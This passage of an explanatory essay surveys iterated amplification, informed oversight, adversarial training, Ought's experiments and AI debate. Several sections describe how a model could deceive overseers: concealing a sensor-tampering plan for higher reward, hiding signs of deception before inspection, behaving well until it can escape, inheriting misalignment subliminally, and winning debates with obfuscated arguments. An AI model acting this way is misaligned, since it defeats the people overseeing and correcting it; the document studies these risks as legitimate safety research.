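where $A_1$, $A_2$ and so on are successive models. The argument has two claims. Training under a well-meaning overseer produces a well-meaning model, provided that the training method is sound and the model still behaves well in unfamiliar situations. And a well-meaning person who works with copies of a well-meaning model forms a well-meaning team. If both claims hold in every round, every model in the sequence is well-meaning, however capable it becomes.

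Iterated amplification would spare developers from aligning a very powerful system all at once, since the overseer would always be slightly more capable than the model in training. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper, guessed at an objection to the start of the sequence, which is that a learner good enough to produce even a dull but aligned $A_1$ might already be powerful enough to develop goals of its own.

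Christiano acknowledged that he had not made either claim precise and that perhaps nobody could. He also noted that the claims might hold only with high probability, and that the chance of failure could grow exponentially from round to round. The argument therefore also needs reliability amplification.

Alex Mennen proposed a less demanding standard, based on the distinction between alignment and capability, which is easy to miss in Go. A program can be aligned but weak if it tries to win but loses to moderately good players. It can also be capable but unaligned. If its value function rated positions arbitrarily, a strong search would be very good at reaching highly rated positions, whether or not they won the game.

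AlphaGo Zero has a little of this problem whenever its value function overrates a bad position, because the search then steers towards it. Mennen argued that the program corrects such errors when the positions that follow turn out worse than it predicted. In his account, the search improves both the program's ability and its aim, and training the network to imitate the search loses a little of both, but the program improves overall because the losses are smaller than the gains. By the same reasoning, iterated amplification can tolerate some loss of alignment in each round of training, as long as the person and the copies restore it in the next.

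Amplification depends on the overseer to notice when a model's aims have drifted. If the overseer can't see the drift, nothing in the process pushes the aims back.

### Can aligned parts form an unaligned whole?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued against the claim about teams in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI published in 2018 with Christiano's replies in the text.

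Yudkowsky began with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who speaks only English follows written rules to produce replies in Chinese. The whole system may understand Chinese although the person in it does not. Yudkowsky pointed out that this person also can't use the room to order the food they like. Similarly, if many kind people each carry out one small step of a program that none of them understands, their kindness doesn't affect what the program does.

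His example was a team whose members each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra but not calculus. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus and that no simple metaphor explains. He argued that if the members understand only their own steps, the understanding must be in the program they are running, and their good intentions don't affect it.

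Christiano replied that he was not assuming aligned parts always make an aligned whole. In his view, systems become unaligned because some process inside them searches for the wrong thing. His plan is to start with models that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that a team of aligned members could still set up a harmful search, in which case "we're back to square one".

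Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo, which he thought stayed aligned because an exact rule scores the end of each game. He described a network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. Suppose developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, run it on from there, and repeat. If the original network stops improving after a while, the training has no signal to show whether the new networks are getting better or worse at Go. Without an outside score, amplification can therefore arrive only at the conclusions the starting system would reach if it ran longer.

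Christiano accepted this limit but did not consider it a strong objection, because he believed people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky agreed that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. He was much less sure about huge numbers of less intelligent people who each live for a day, and he doubted they would ever invent the wheel. Christiano thought they disagreed mainly about how far people can divide up thinking, and he hoped to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks where their predictions differed.

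*Universality and security amplification* gives an example of how a sensible team could go wrong. Someone asks a copy what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question seems harmless, but together they start a search for whatever best fits the description, including any mistakes in it. The result may be a plan the user would want to stop.

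The claim about teams is therefore true only if the people asking the questions have good intentions, common sense and knowledge of which combinations start a harmful search. Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage this already, but his optimism depended mainly on researchers developing a better theory of what makes a system resist correction.

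## Can the trained model be kept safe without falling behind?

Even if the person and the copies form a well-meaning team, training still has to turn the team's slow answers into a fast model. Ofer, a commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, thought making this step safe was the hardest challenge in the approach. Christiano also took the problem seriously, and in 2018 he named the difficulty of ruling out rare, disastrous failures as one of the most likely reasons that aligning prosaic AI might be impossible.

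### Why a good copy may not be safe

In distillation, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its answers match the team's, and nobody chooses how the model produces them. As with Christiano's benchmark, a model that is trying to help and one that agrees for its own reasons look the same during training.

Christiano illustrated this with aliens who take humans out of a simulation and train them to solve mathematical problems. After a few generations of selection, the humans solve every problem the aliens set. The aliens might conclude that humans are faithful problem-solvers, but these humans may work only because they believe they would otherwise die, and might behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

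Even extensive testing can miss rare failures. A model with a failure rate of $p$ passes all $n$ random tests with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is still 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$. A model that passes a million tests could therefore plausibly fail three times in a million uses, or 3,000 times in a billion. This estimate also assumes that later questions resemble the tests, so it does not cover a model that behaves well during training and badly afterwards.

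A model can also pick up faults that nobody can find in its training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. A student model trained on a teacher's output can take on the teacher's preferences, and even its misalignment, despite researchers having filtered out every visible trace of them. This happens when the student and teacher share a base model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers don't observe it when their base models differ.

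*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which are numbers that shift a network's behaviour when added to its internal signals. A teacher instructed to favour something behaves much as if such a vector had been added, and a student trained on its output learns a similar one.

Iterated amplification meets the condition for subliminal learning, because X trains on answers that earlier copies of X helped to produce. If X acquired a harmful trait, the next version might inherit it even though the person had approved every answer. A helpful trait might persist in the same way. The effect could be weaker here, though, because a person combines the copies' answers. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists whether traits survive repeated rounds of distillation as an open question. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning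 in Large Language Models* (2026) says that researchers know comparatively little about how to prevent the effect.

### An overseer that sees the model's reasons

Christiano's safeguards rely on an overseer considerably more capable than the model being trained, and amplification is supposed to provide that overseer. The overseer also has to know whatever the model knows about the consequences of an action, as in the water-supply example. Researchers call this informed oversight.

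An obvious approach is to make the model explain itself. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders examines a version in which the model gives an action and an explanation together. Its reward is the overseer's rating of the action plus a bonus for an informative explanation. But a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. Suppose the plan that tampers with the water sensors gets 9 points from an overseer who doesn't understand it and 2 from one who does. With a bonus of 4 points, the model gets 6 points if it explains the plan and 9 if it conceals the plan's purpose.

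A newer method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), is meant to remove the incentive for long deceptive plans without requiring the overseer to detect them. Filan discussed it with David Lindner of Google DeepMind in June 2025. Training rewards each action according to whether a person thinks it is generally a good thing to do, and ignores its later consequences. A harmless-looking step therefore earns no extra reward for setting up a trick five steps later. But a brilliant step also goes unrewarded if the overseer can't foresee its value, so the method gives up some ability unless the overseer is very well informed.

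The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more ambitious idea called mechanistic anomaly detection. If researchers understood why a model normally gives good answers, they could notice when a particular answer looked good for some other reason. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, writes that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has put the idea "mostly on the back burner".

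### Adversarial training

Informed oversight helps in situations that come up during training. For other situations, Christiano's plan relies on adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model behave badly. This needs an adversary that can find failures before they happen in use, and an overseer that recognises them.

Searching for failures may bring steeply diminishing returns. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. An adversary looking for them one after another would find 15 in the first day and only eight more in the rest of the year. The world is far more varied than any training process, so it would probably trigger some of the failures the adversary missed.

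Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's standard, under which a model succeeds if it always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. In his 2020 overview, Hubinger compares two ways for an amplified overseer to enforce this. The overseer can inspect the model from time to time, but the model may have learned to deceive and hide the signs before an inspection. Or developers can train the model throughout to pass the inspection, which might prevent deception from developing or might produce a model that passes without being safe. Hubinger suggests inspecting instead for a simpler property, that the model chooses answers by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, without considering the answers' effects.

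*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), on which Buck Shlegeris also worked, tried adversarial training on the modest task of filtering out text from a language model in which someone came to harm. People used a software tool to help them find mistakes made by the classifier that did the filtering. Later results on robustness have been mixed. KataGo still lost to new attacks after nine rounds of adversarial training, and in OpenAI's 2025 tests, longer thinking defeated many attacks, with important exceptions.

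### Interpretability and verification

An overseer that could read a model's reasoning wouldn't need to find the exact input that causes a failure. Christiano thought this was more feasible for catching deliberate harm than for catching mistakes. Working against people takes intelligence, and training makes a part of the network intelligent only if that part does something during training. The dangerous reasoning should therefore be active on ordinary training questions, where researchers can look for it.

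He also warned against using such tools to train away one fault after another. After many rounds, the only faults left may be those that people can't understand. He thought developers should treat the discovery of a single potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great faith in their methods.

Verification would prove that no input leads to bad behaviour. The proof needs an exact definition of bad behaviour, which Christiano's plan still lacked. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition and proving that the fast model never does anything the slow one would reject. A commenter objected that such a guarantee could take many more calls to the model than training did. Christiano replied that the extra computation might be small if the safety property was easy to satisfy and the task itself used most of the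 model's capacity.

ARC is working on an alternative that resembles both methods. It hopes to calculate from a network's weights how often the network will cause a catastrophe, and to train it to lower that figure. Suppose this analysis showed that a model does harm only when three internal signals are on together, and that each is on for one input in 1,000. If the signals are independent, the model does harm once in a billion inputs, and a test on a million inputs would almost certainly miss it. But if the signals tend to come on together, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000, so the method depends on finding every such connection.

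The ARC researcher counts among the programme's best results an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. However, the algorithm's accuracy is an average over networks with random weights. Trained networks have structure that such a calculation would miss, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to detect and use that structure. ARC has also done very little concrete work on realistic inputs. The researcher thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

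### Copying the team or earning its approval

Developers also have to choose whether X imitates the team's answers, as it did in the 2018 experiment, or learns to give answers that the team rates highly.

Imitation works badly when the student can't do what the teacher does. *Against mimicry*, an essay by Christiano on Arbital, gives the example of a person who can stack blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A robot takes ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail in almost exactly the same way as the person. Since the person never stacks that slowly, the robot's closest imitation is to fail every time. By one standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the difference between the robot's behaviour and the person's is $\ln(1/0.05)\approx 3.0$ if the robot always fails and infinite if it ever stacks the blocks.

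The same could happen when the team becomes much more capable than X. If X can't reproduce the team's careful arguments, it may still reproduce the team's occasional confident mistakes.

Approval avoids this problem because the team can give slow stacking a high rating. It may also make X more capable than imitation would because, as Hubinger notes, people often recognise good ideas that they would not have had themselves. But X might also learn to produce ideas that are convincing and wrong. If those ideas take years to fail, approval will look like the better method until they do.

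Hubinger considers training for approval harder to prove safe. Perfect imitation leads to HCH, which contains only people. Training for approval leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model tries to win the approval of a person who consults an older model. To show that this tree is safe, researchers would have to understand all of its models. A related concern, raised in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), is that a system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly supplies its training signal, as the overseer does in approval training.

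Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the strongest claim for the safety of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it, so a system that gained control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a human.

Cohen and Hutter also dispute that a deceptive agent could survive inside an imitator by behaving well until training ended. The network would need a part that works out what a human would do, and during training the agent could only approve that part's output. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should replace the agent with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive. It also concerns imitation of humans, and the fact that no human has ever taken over the world is much weaker evidence that a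 person working with thousands of copies of a capable model would not.

Developers could combine the two methods by rewarding X for approval but penalising it for straying far from an imitation of the team, much as the Diplomacy agents stayed close to human play. Christiano thought this might help, but he was more concerned that the overseer's weaknesses needed fixing anyway, because a competitive system must be able to search for highly rated actions when people use it. Another commenter replied that an overseer could run such a search more safely than a training algorithm, because the overseer knows the situation and can adjust the search to fit.

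### What safety would cost

In March 2017 Christiano worked out how much extra computation his method might need. He wrote the total overhead as

$$\text{overhead}=a+b\times c$$

Here $a$ is the slowdown from learning what to reward and from training the model to be robust, $b$ is the number of calls to the overseer for each call to the model, and $c$ is the cost of an overseer call relative to a model call. He said he would be happy with values such as

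$$10\%+0.01\%\times 1000=20\%$$

The overseer in this example costs 1,000 times as much as the model, but training consults it only once in 10,000 calls. The result changes greatly with either number:

| Model calls for each overseer call | Relative cost of an overseer call | Overhead, with $a$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,010% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,010% |

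These figures are targets, and the 2018 experiment, which doubled the computation, did not reach the 20 per cent.

A chain of separate models, each taking a fifth as much training as the next, would add the 25 per cent mentioned earlier, because

$$\tfrac15+\tfrac1{25}+\tfrac1{125}+\dots=\tfrac14$$

If every model in the chain also had the 20 per cent overhead, the total cost would be 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 times that of training the last model unsafely.

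Christiano suggested starting each model from the previous one's weights to reduce the cost of training the chain. Teacher and student would then have the common origin that subliminal learning depends on. Starting each model from a different base should avoid subliminal learning, but developers would have to repeat more of the training.

A fixed overhead of 20 per cent would still miss Christiano's aim, which is for the percentage to shrink towards zero. It could shrink if larger projects needed no more judgements from the overseer than smaller ones. Suppose a model always needs a million judgements, and each costs as much as 1,000 model calls. The judgements would add 10 per cent to the cost of training with ten billion model calls, but only 0.1 per cent with a trillion.

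The slowdown $a$ would have to shrink as well. Christiano thought this plausible but far from certain. Learning to leave people in control might not become much harder as tasks become more complex, and training for robustness could even improve a model's performance.

### How likely is it to work?

Hubinger distinguishes training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a method without losing that lead, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI. Christiano's calculation concerns training, so a method could meet his 20 per cent target and still produce a system that couldn't, for instance, control a robot's hand precisely. A method could also be uncompetitive in training because no model ever passes its safety checks.

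In the same post as the calculation, Christiano estimated that his strategy had perhaps a 50 per cent chance of success. The estimate covered only model-free reinforcement learning, so it left out systems that plan with a model of the world, such as the one he used as his benchmark. He also called the scheme extremely incomplete and said his greatest technical uncertainty was whether models could be robust enough to avoid malign behaviour.

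Ofer was much less hopeful and gave a set of estimates. He supposed that OpenAI, working as fast as possible on $10 million a year, could build a general AI in some number of years. He then estimated how long building an aligned one by iterated amplification would take.

| Time needed, compared with the fastest route | Ofer's probability that this would be enough |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.1% |
| 1.1 times | 3% |
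| 1.2 times | 3% |
| 1.5 times | 4% |
| 2 times | 5% |
| 5 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 60% |

This leaves a 40 per cent chance that even 100 times as long would not be enough. Ofer argued that developers who can use any network and any search method will probably find a more capable system than developers limited to methods they trust. He acknowledged that he knew of no strong evidence either way. His estimates assumed a narrow version of the proposal, in which distillation uses only supervised learning and whatever makes it safe.

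Christiano's 20 per cent is the extra computation needed once the method exists, while Ofer's table includes the time needed to develop it. A method that needs little extra computation could still take decades to invent. Even allowing for this difference, the two clearly disagreed. Christiano has estimated that a safe system would need to be about 90 per cent as efficient as its unsafe rivals. If the same standard applied to development time, it would correspond to Ofer's figure of 1.1 times, to which he gave only a 3 per cent chance.

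Ofer still thought amplification might be the most promising approach, but he expected it to need help from governments. He said the world might have to stop anyone with $10 million from buying millions of hours of GPU time. Another participant put the chance that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50 per cent, and was asked whether "fine" meant survival or something close to an ideal future. Participants also discussed how hard it is to tell, when a safety method makes little progress, whether safe and competitive AI is too hard to build, the method is wrong or the work has started too early.

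### Could thinking replace learning?

In a later forum exchange about a plan that relied on the safety of pure imitation, a critic questioned whether a safe system could perform well enough, however cheaply developers could train it. The critic argued that pure imitation would sacrifice too much ability, because people keep learning for months and years as they work on a problem, and a model trained only to imitate them would not.

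The critic proposed a test in which AlphaZero would train at chess by self-play until it reached an Elo rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and then stop. A general-purpose network would then be trained on the record of how the program improved. The test was whether that network could continue the improvement to 3,500 just by thinking, without self-play or further changes to its weights. A player rated 2,500 would expect to score only about one point in 317 games against one rated 3,500. The critic felt very strongly that the network would fail.

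Gwern, another participant, replied that a language model could carry out AlphaZero's loop in writing. It could write down a position with its estimated values, work through some likely continuations, correct the estimates and then learn to predict the corrected version. The critic didn't dispute this but pointed out that the learning step changes the network's weights, so this is another form of the continued learning that pure imitation lacks.

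The plan's author first said the network would certainly fail. He later argued that a future imitation learner could succeed if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero, so his answer also relies on extensive practice.

AlphaGo Zero's results show how much a trained model can improve by thinking, without further learning. Search raised its trained network's rating by 2,130 points while the weights stayed the same. But the search could use the exact rules of Go, and the network guiding it had already learned from 29 million games.

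Iterated amplification is less restricted than the network in the critic's test, because X's weights change in every round. But they change only to match what the team has worked out, so if some knowledge comes only from trial and error, the team has to carry out the trials. Developers could instead add a separate process that trains the model to increase a score, but the argument that imitation is safe would no longer apply to the result. In the critic's example, a Pac-Man program that imitates people who are always nice to the ghosts will soon stop being nice to them if it then trains to increase its score.

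## What has been tried with people and language models?

Iterated amplification can only be as good as the team that produces its training targets, so its success depends heavily on whether people can divide up thinking. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about this. Ought, a research organisation that Christiano helped to fund, ran several early experiments on what it called factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by splitting it into pieces that someone can solve without knowing about the rest.

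### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work on mathematical puzzles in relay. The puzzles came from the website Project Euler and required both a mathematical idea and working code. Each programmer had ten minutes to read the notes and code left by earlier programmers, add to them, and hand over to someone who had not seen that work. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle.

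The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours, or about 288 turns, which averages seven turns per puzzle. Many puzzles therefore had too few turns for a fair test. Goldhaber and Evans note in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that there was no rigorous comparison with people working alone. They concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone.

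The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total without solving the puzzle. A wrong line of code stayed in the program to the end, because a ten-minute turn was too short for a player to understand both the puzzle and the program, which was necessary to find the error. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

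Relay players could read the whole puzzle, but in iterated amplification, a copy of the model may see only its own subquestion. Ought's later experiments came closer to this restriction.

### Judging an answer one step at a time

Ought first had people complete tasks by splitting them into subtasks, but even moderately interesting tasks needed enormous trees of subtasks. In March 2019 it switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Ought also saw no reason to rebuild an ability from small pieces if an expert or a trained model already had it. And a demonstration doesn't show how to rate an attempt that falls short of it, which was the problem with the block-stacking robot.

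In the new experiments, a judge had to work out what a music critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a different judge, who also had to choose between two rival answers. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the review.

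Ought did not get this to work reliably. One tree ran for more than two months, with 22 people working on 195 assignments, without reaching an answer. To keep trees small, Ought then had the two experts agree on one branch to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. Ought had also expected people to develop good ways of questioning as they tried to win. Self-play programs discover strategies this way, but they play millions of games. Many of the human players' strategies suited only the rules of this game and the music reviews.

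Ought (2020) describes a simpler experiment that followed. Experts wrote 51 claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews, about half of them true, and built an argument for every claim, including the false ones. Other experts chose quotations that undermined the arguments. Each judge saw a single step of an argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

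| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so the larger arguments helped. But the figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the results, and used a different rule for each row. With two other rules, accuracy in the last row was only 59 and 55 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the data don't show whether adding subclaims made a real difference.

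Some mistakes came from seeing only part of the text. In one case, an expert defended the false claim that a film was about high-school activists by quoting the critic's remark that the activists were "rich kids angry at their parents". The critic meant immature adults. A reader of the whole review could tell this from scattered details, such as one character's college degree, but no short quotation would have corrected the impression.

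Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, a tool for forecasters. By then it had also tried using GPT-2, an early language model, to split questions into smaller ones. The model's split matched a person's only 15 per cent of the time on questions such as how much all the world's beards weigh. Language models were too weak for a proper test, and the human experiments had neither confirmed factored cognition nor ruled it out.

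### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI tested decomposition on a much larger scale by training GPT-3 to summarise novels. Christiano co-managed the team. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. A simple program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins several summaries together for the model to summarise again, until one summary covers the whole book. If every level cuts the length to a tenth, a book of 100,000 words shrinks to 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. The model also receives earlier summaries from the same level, which provide some context about the story so far.

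People supervised GPT-3 one step at a time. They first wrote summaries for it to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries. A reward model learned to predict their preferences, and GPT-3 was trained to write summaries that the reward model would score highly. People read only the text that went into each step, so they didn't have to read the whole book. Collecting judgements of whole-book summaries from people who had read the book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

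For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which GPT-3 had seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

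The experiment also gives some evidence on whether to train by imitation or approval. Wu and colleagues trained two smaller models to summarise single passages. One imitated 20,000 human summaries, while the other imitated 10,000 and then learned from 10,000 human comparisons of summaries. The second model's summaries were clearly better. People also took only a third as long to compare summaries as to write one.

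The summaries of whole books were worse than those at any single step, because errors built up from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. At the next level, the model can't correct this because it no longer has the original text. The people supervising that level can't correct it either, since they judge a summary only against the summaries below it and so give a good score to one that faithfully repeats the error.

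Summaries can also lose details that matter only in combination. A love story may develop through small gestures, each too minor to be included in its chapter's summary. Wu and colleagues thought a learned way of splitting the book might help with some of these problems but not with this one. Training on the higher levels was also difficult. A model trained on just the first section of each tree did about as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the final model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before.

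Wu and colleagues regarded their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. Unlike the algorithmic experiment of 2018, it used real people and a task without a single correct answer. But they left out the last distillation step, in which one model would learn to summarize a whole book directly. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, far fewer than a novel contains.

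### Debate, or self-play with a different game

Christiano also worked on a proposal that keeps self-play and replaces the game. He and his co-authors came upon it while trying to understand amplification better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training two copies of a model to argue in front of a person:

1. Both copies, here called Alice and Bob, receive a question.
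2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and both copies train to win.

After training, the developers can stop at step 2 and use the answer without a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Go shows why this could be true even when the players are far stronger than the judge. A beginner can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good. But if another copy of AlphaZero plays its best reply and the two finish the game, the beginner only has to count the score. The reasons for the move are spread across a vast tree of possible games, and one game between strong players gives evidence about the whole tree.

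An argument can work in the same way. Suppose Alice is asked how many prime numbers are below 1,000, and she says 170 when the true answer is 168. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and claims 95 below 500 and 75 above. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 73, so he challenges that half. Alice has to divide it in the same way, and after ten divisions in total she is defending a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 517 is prime. The judge checks that 517 is 11 times 47 and gives Bob the win. The judge has done some addition and one division, without counting the primes.

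Irving and colleagues make this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they need. They replace the person with a program $H$ whose running time grows only polynomially, for example as the square or cube of the question's length. If $H$ answers alone, it can solve only the problems that such a program can work out. If it checks a solution that someone else has found, it can handle problems like sudoku, which belong to the class NP. A debate about a question $q$ asks whether

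$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\;H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$$

is true. In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she can answer him, and so on until $H$ decides in her favour. If the number of statements may grow polynomially too, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of them seem far beyond what $H$ could even check alone.

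The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge is always right about the last step. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether real people judge well enough.

Debate is zero-sum, like Go, so a player using an equilibrium strategy can't be beaten on average. In debate, this guarantee holds only for the particular judge, and if that judge always believes a certain falsehood, the unbeatable strategy is to say it. Irving and colleagues worry about this because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They suggest using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly.

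Debate training could also cycle. Both copies of the model might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither is lying. One of them might then start to lie and win for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents may help, as in other forms of self-play.

### Convincing a judge with six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from only six of its non-black pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random.

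In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing three pixels each, which they could choose but not change. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. To make the test hard, the experimenters tried all nine lies for each image and counted the liar as the winner if any lie succeeded.

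| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar may change the claim | Debate, liar must keep to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar name a digit in advance mattered a great deal, because otherwise the liar could change its answer to fit whatever pixels the honest player had shown. The random-pixel figures aren't directly comparable with the last column, where the judge's task is easier because it chooses between two digits instead of ten, but also harder because an opponent picks the most convincing pixels for the most convincing lie.

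The judge still accepted a lie for about one image in nine, often that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. The players could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest player could not point to the empty space where an 8 would have had a line. Ought's experts had the same difficulty refuting claims with quotations, because they could not quote something that wasn't in the review.

In this experiment, a tree search chose the debaters' moves without any learning. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and could query the judge directly. The experiment therefore tested whether the honest debater wins when both sides play well, not whether self-play would teach a model to debate honestly. The debaters' advantage over the judge was also that they had more information, whereas debate is meant for models that reason better than their judge.

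### Training models to win debates

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained language models to debate using data from self-play, a step the digit experiment had left out. The models debated questions about long texts, and other language models acted as judges. The judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win.

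For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained models as consultants, which try to persuade the judge with no opponent present. Better-trained consultants did not make the judges more accurate. Debaters and consultants were both trained to be convincing, so the presence of an opponent seems to have made the difference, as the theory of debate predicts. Debate training also appeared to encourage stronger and more informative arguments.

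These results are encouraging for debate but come from one reading task. The judges were models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would benefit in the same way. In a reading task, a debater can also point to a passage that proves an answer right, but many questions about plans or values have no such passage.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the example with the primes, Bob could win because he knew which half of Alice's count was wrong, but he might not always know this. Irving and colleagues had already asked whether a debater could include a flaw that its opponent failed to point out. In 2020, after studying debates between people, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a harder version, which became known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that neither side knows where the mistake is.

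Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,000 steps for a false conclusion. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but every step looks fine to him. If he challenges one at random, he will probably pick a sound step and lose. He could instead tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument, and the judge can't tell the two cases apart. Alice doesn't need to know where the mistake is either, so making such an argument may be much easier than refuting it.

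In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new set of rules, called prover-estimator debate. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In an argument with 1,000 steps, it can give each step a probability of 99.8 per cent, which leaves only a 14 per cent chance that all of them hold, if the steps are independent. A prover that doesn't know which step is false can't easily show which estimate is wrong.

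Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that under these rules an honest debater can win without needing much more computation than its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument is not stable, because raising the estimate for each step from 99.8 to 99.99 per cent raises the chance that every step holds from 14 to 90 per cent. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that survives small errors, for example one with several independent lines of evidence. It isn't clear that every important truth has such an argument. The theorem also concerns idealised debaters and was not a test with trained models.

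### Amplification and distillation without an overseer

In April 2025 the company Deep Cogito released five language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and said it had trained them by iterated distillation and amplification. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) calls the method an alignment strategy that is "not upper bounded by overseer intelligence".

Deep Cogito amplified a single model's effort on a question. The model used more computation to reach a better answer and was then trained to give that answer directly. A footnote compares the methods to letting a model reason in writing, checking its answers and sampling several responses. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), which introduced larger models in July, compares the loop to AlphaGo's, with written reasoning in place of the tree search. For the largest model, which had 671 billion parameters, the training signal covered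 the reasoning as well as the final answer.

This is expert iteration, but Deep Cogito doesn't mention people splitting the questions, combining the answers or judging the reasoning. It lists "human data generation" among its costs, so people did contribute something, but it doesn't explain what they did. It also says that it used the method in every subject, including those without a verifier, but doesn't explain how it determined which answers were better during training.

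Christiano and Deep Cogito, who both use the name, also take opposite views of the overseer. Christiano wants the overseer to stay more capable than the model being trained, while Deep Cogito treats the overseer's ability as a limit to overcome. The company acknowledges that builders of superintelligence need ways to supervise systems much smarter than people, but it doesn't describe one.

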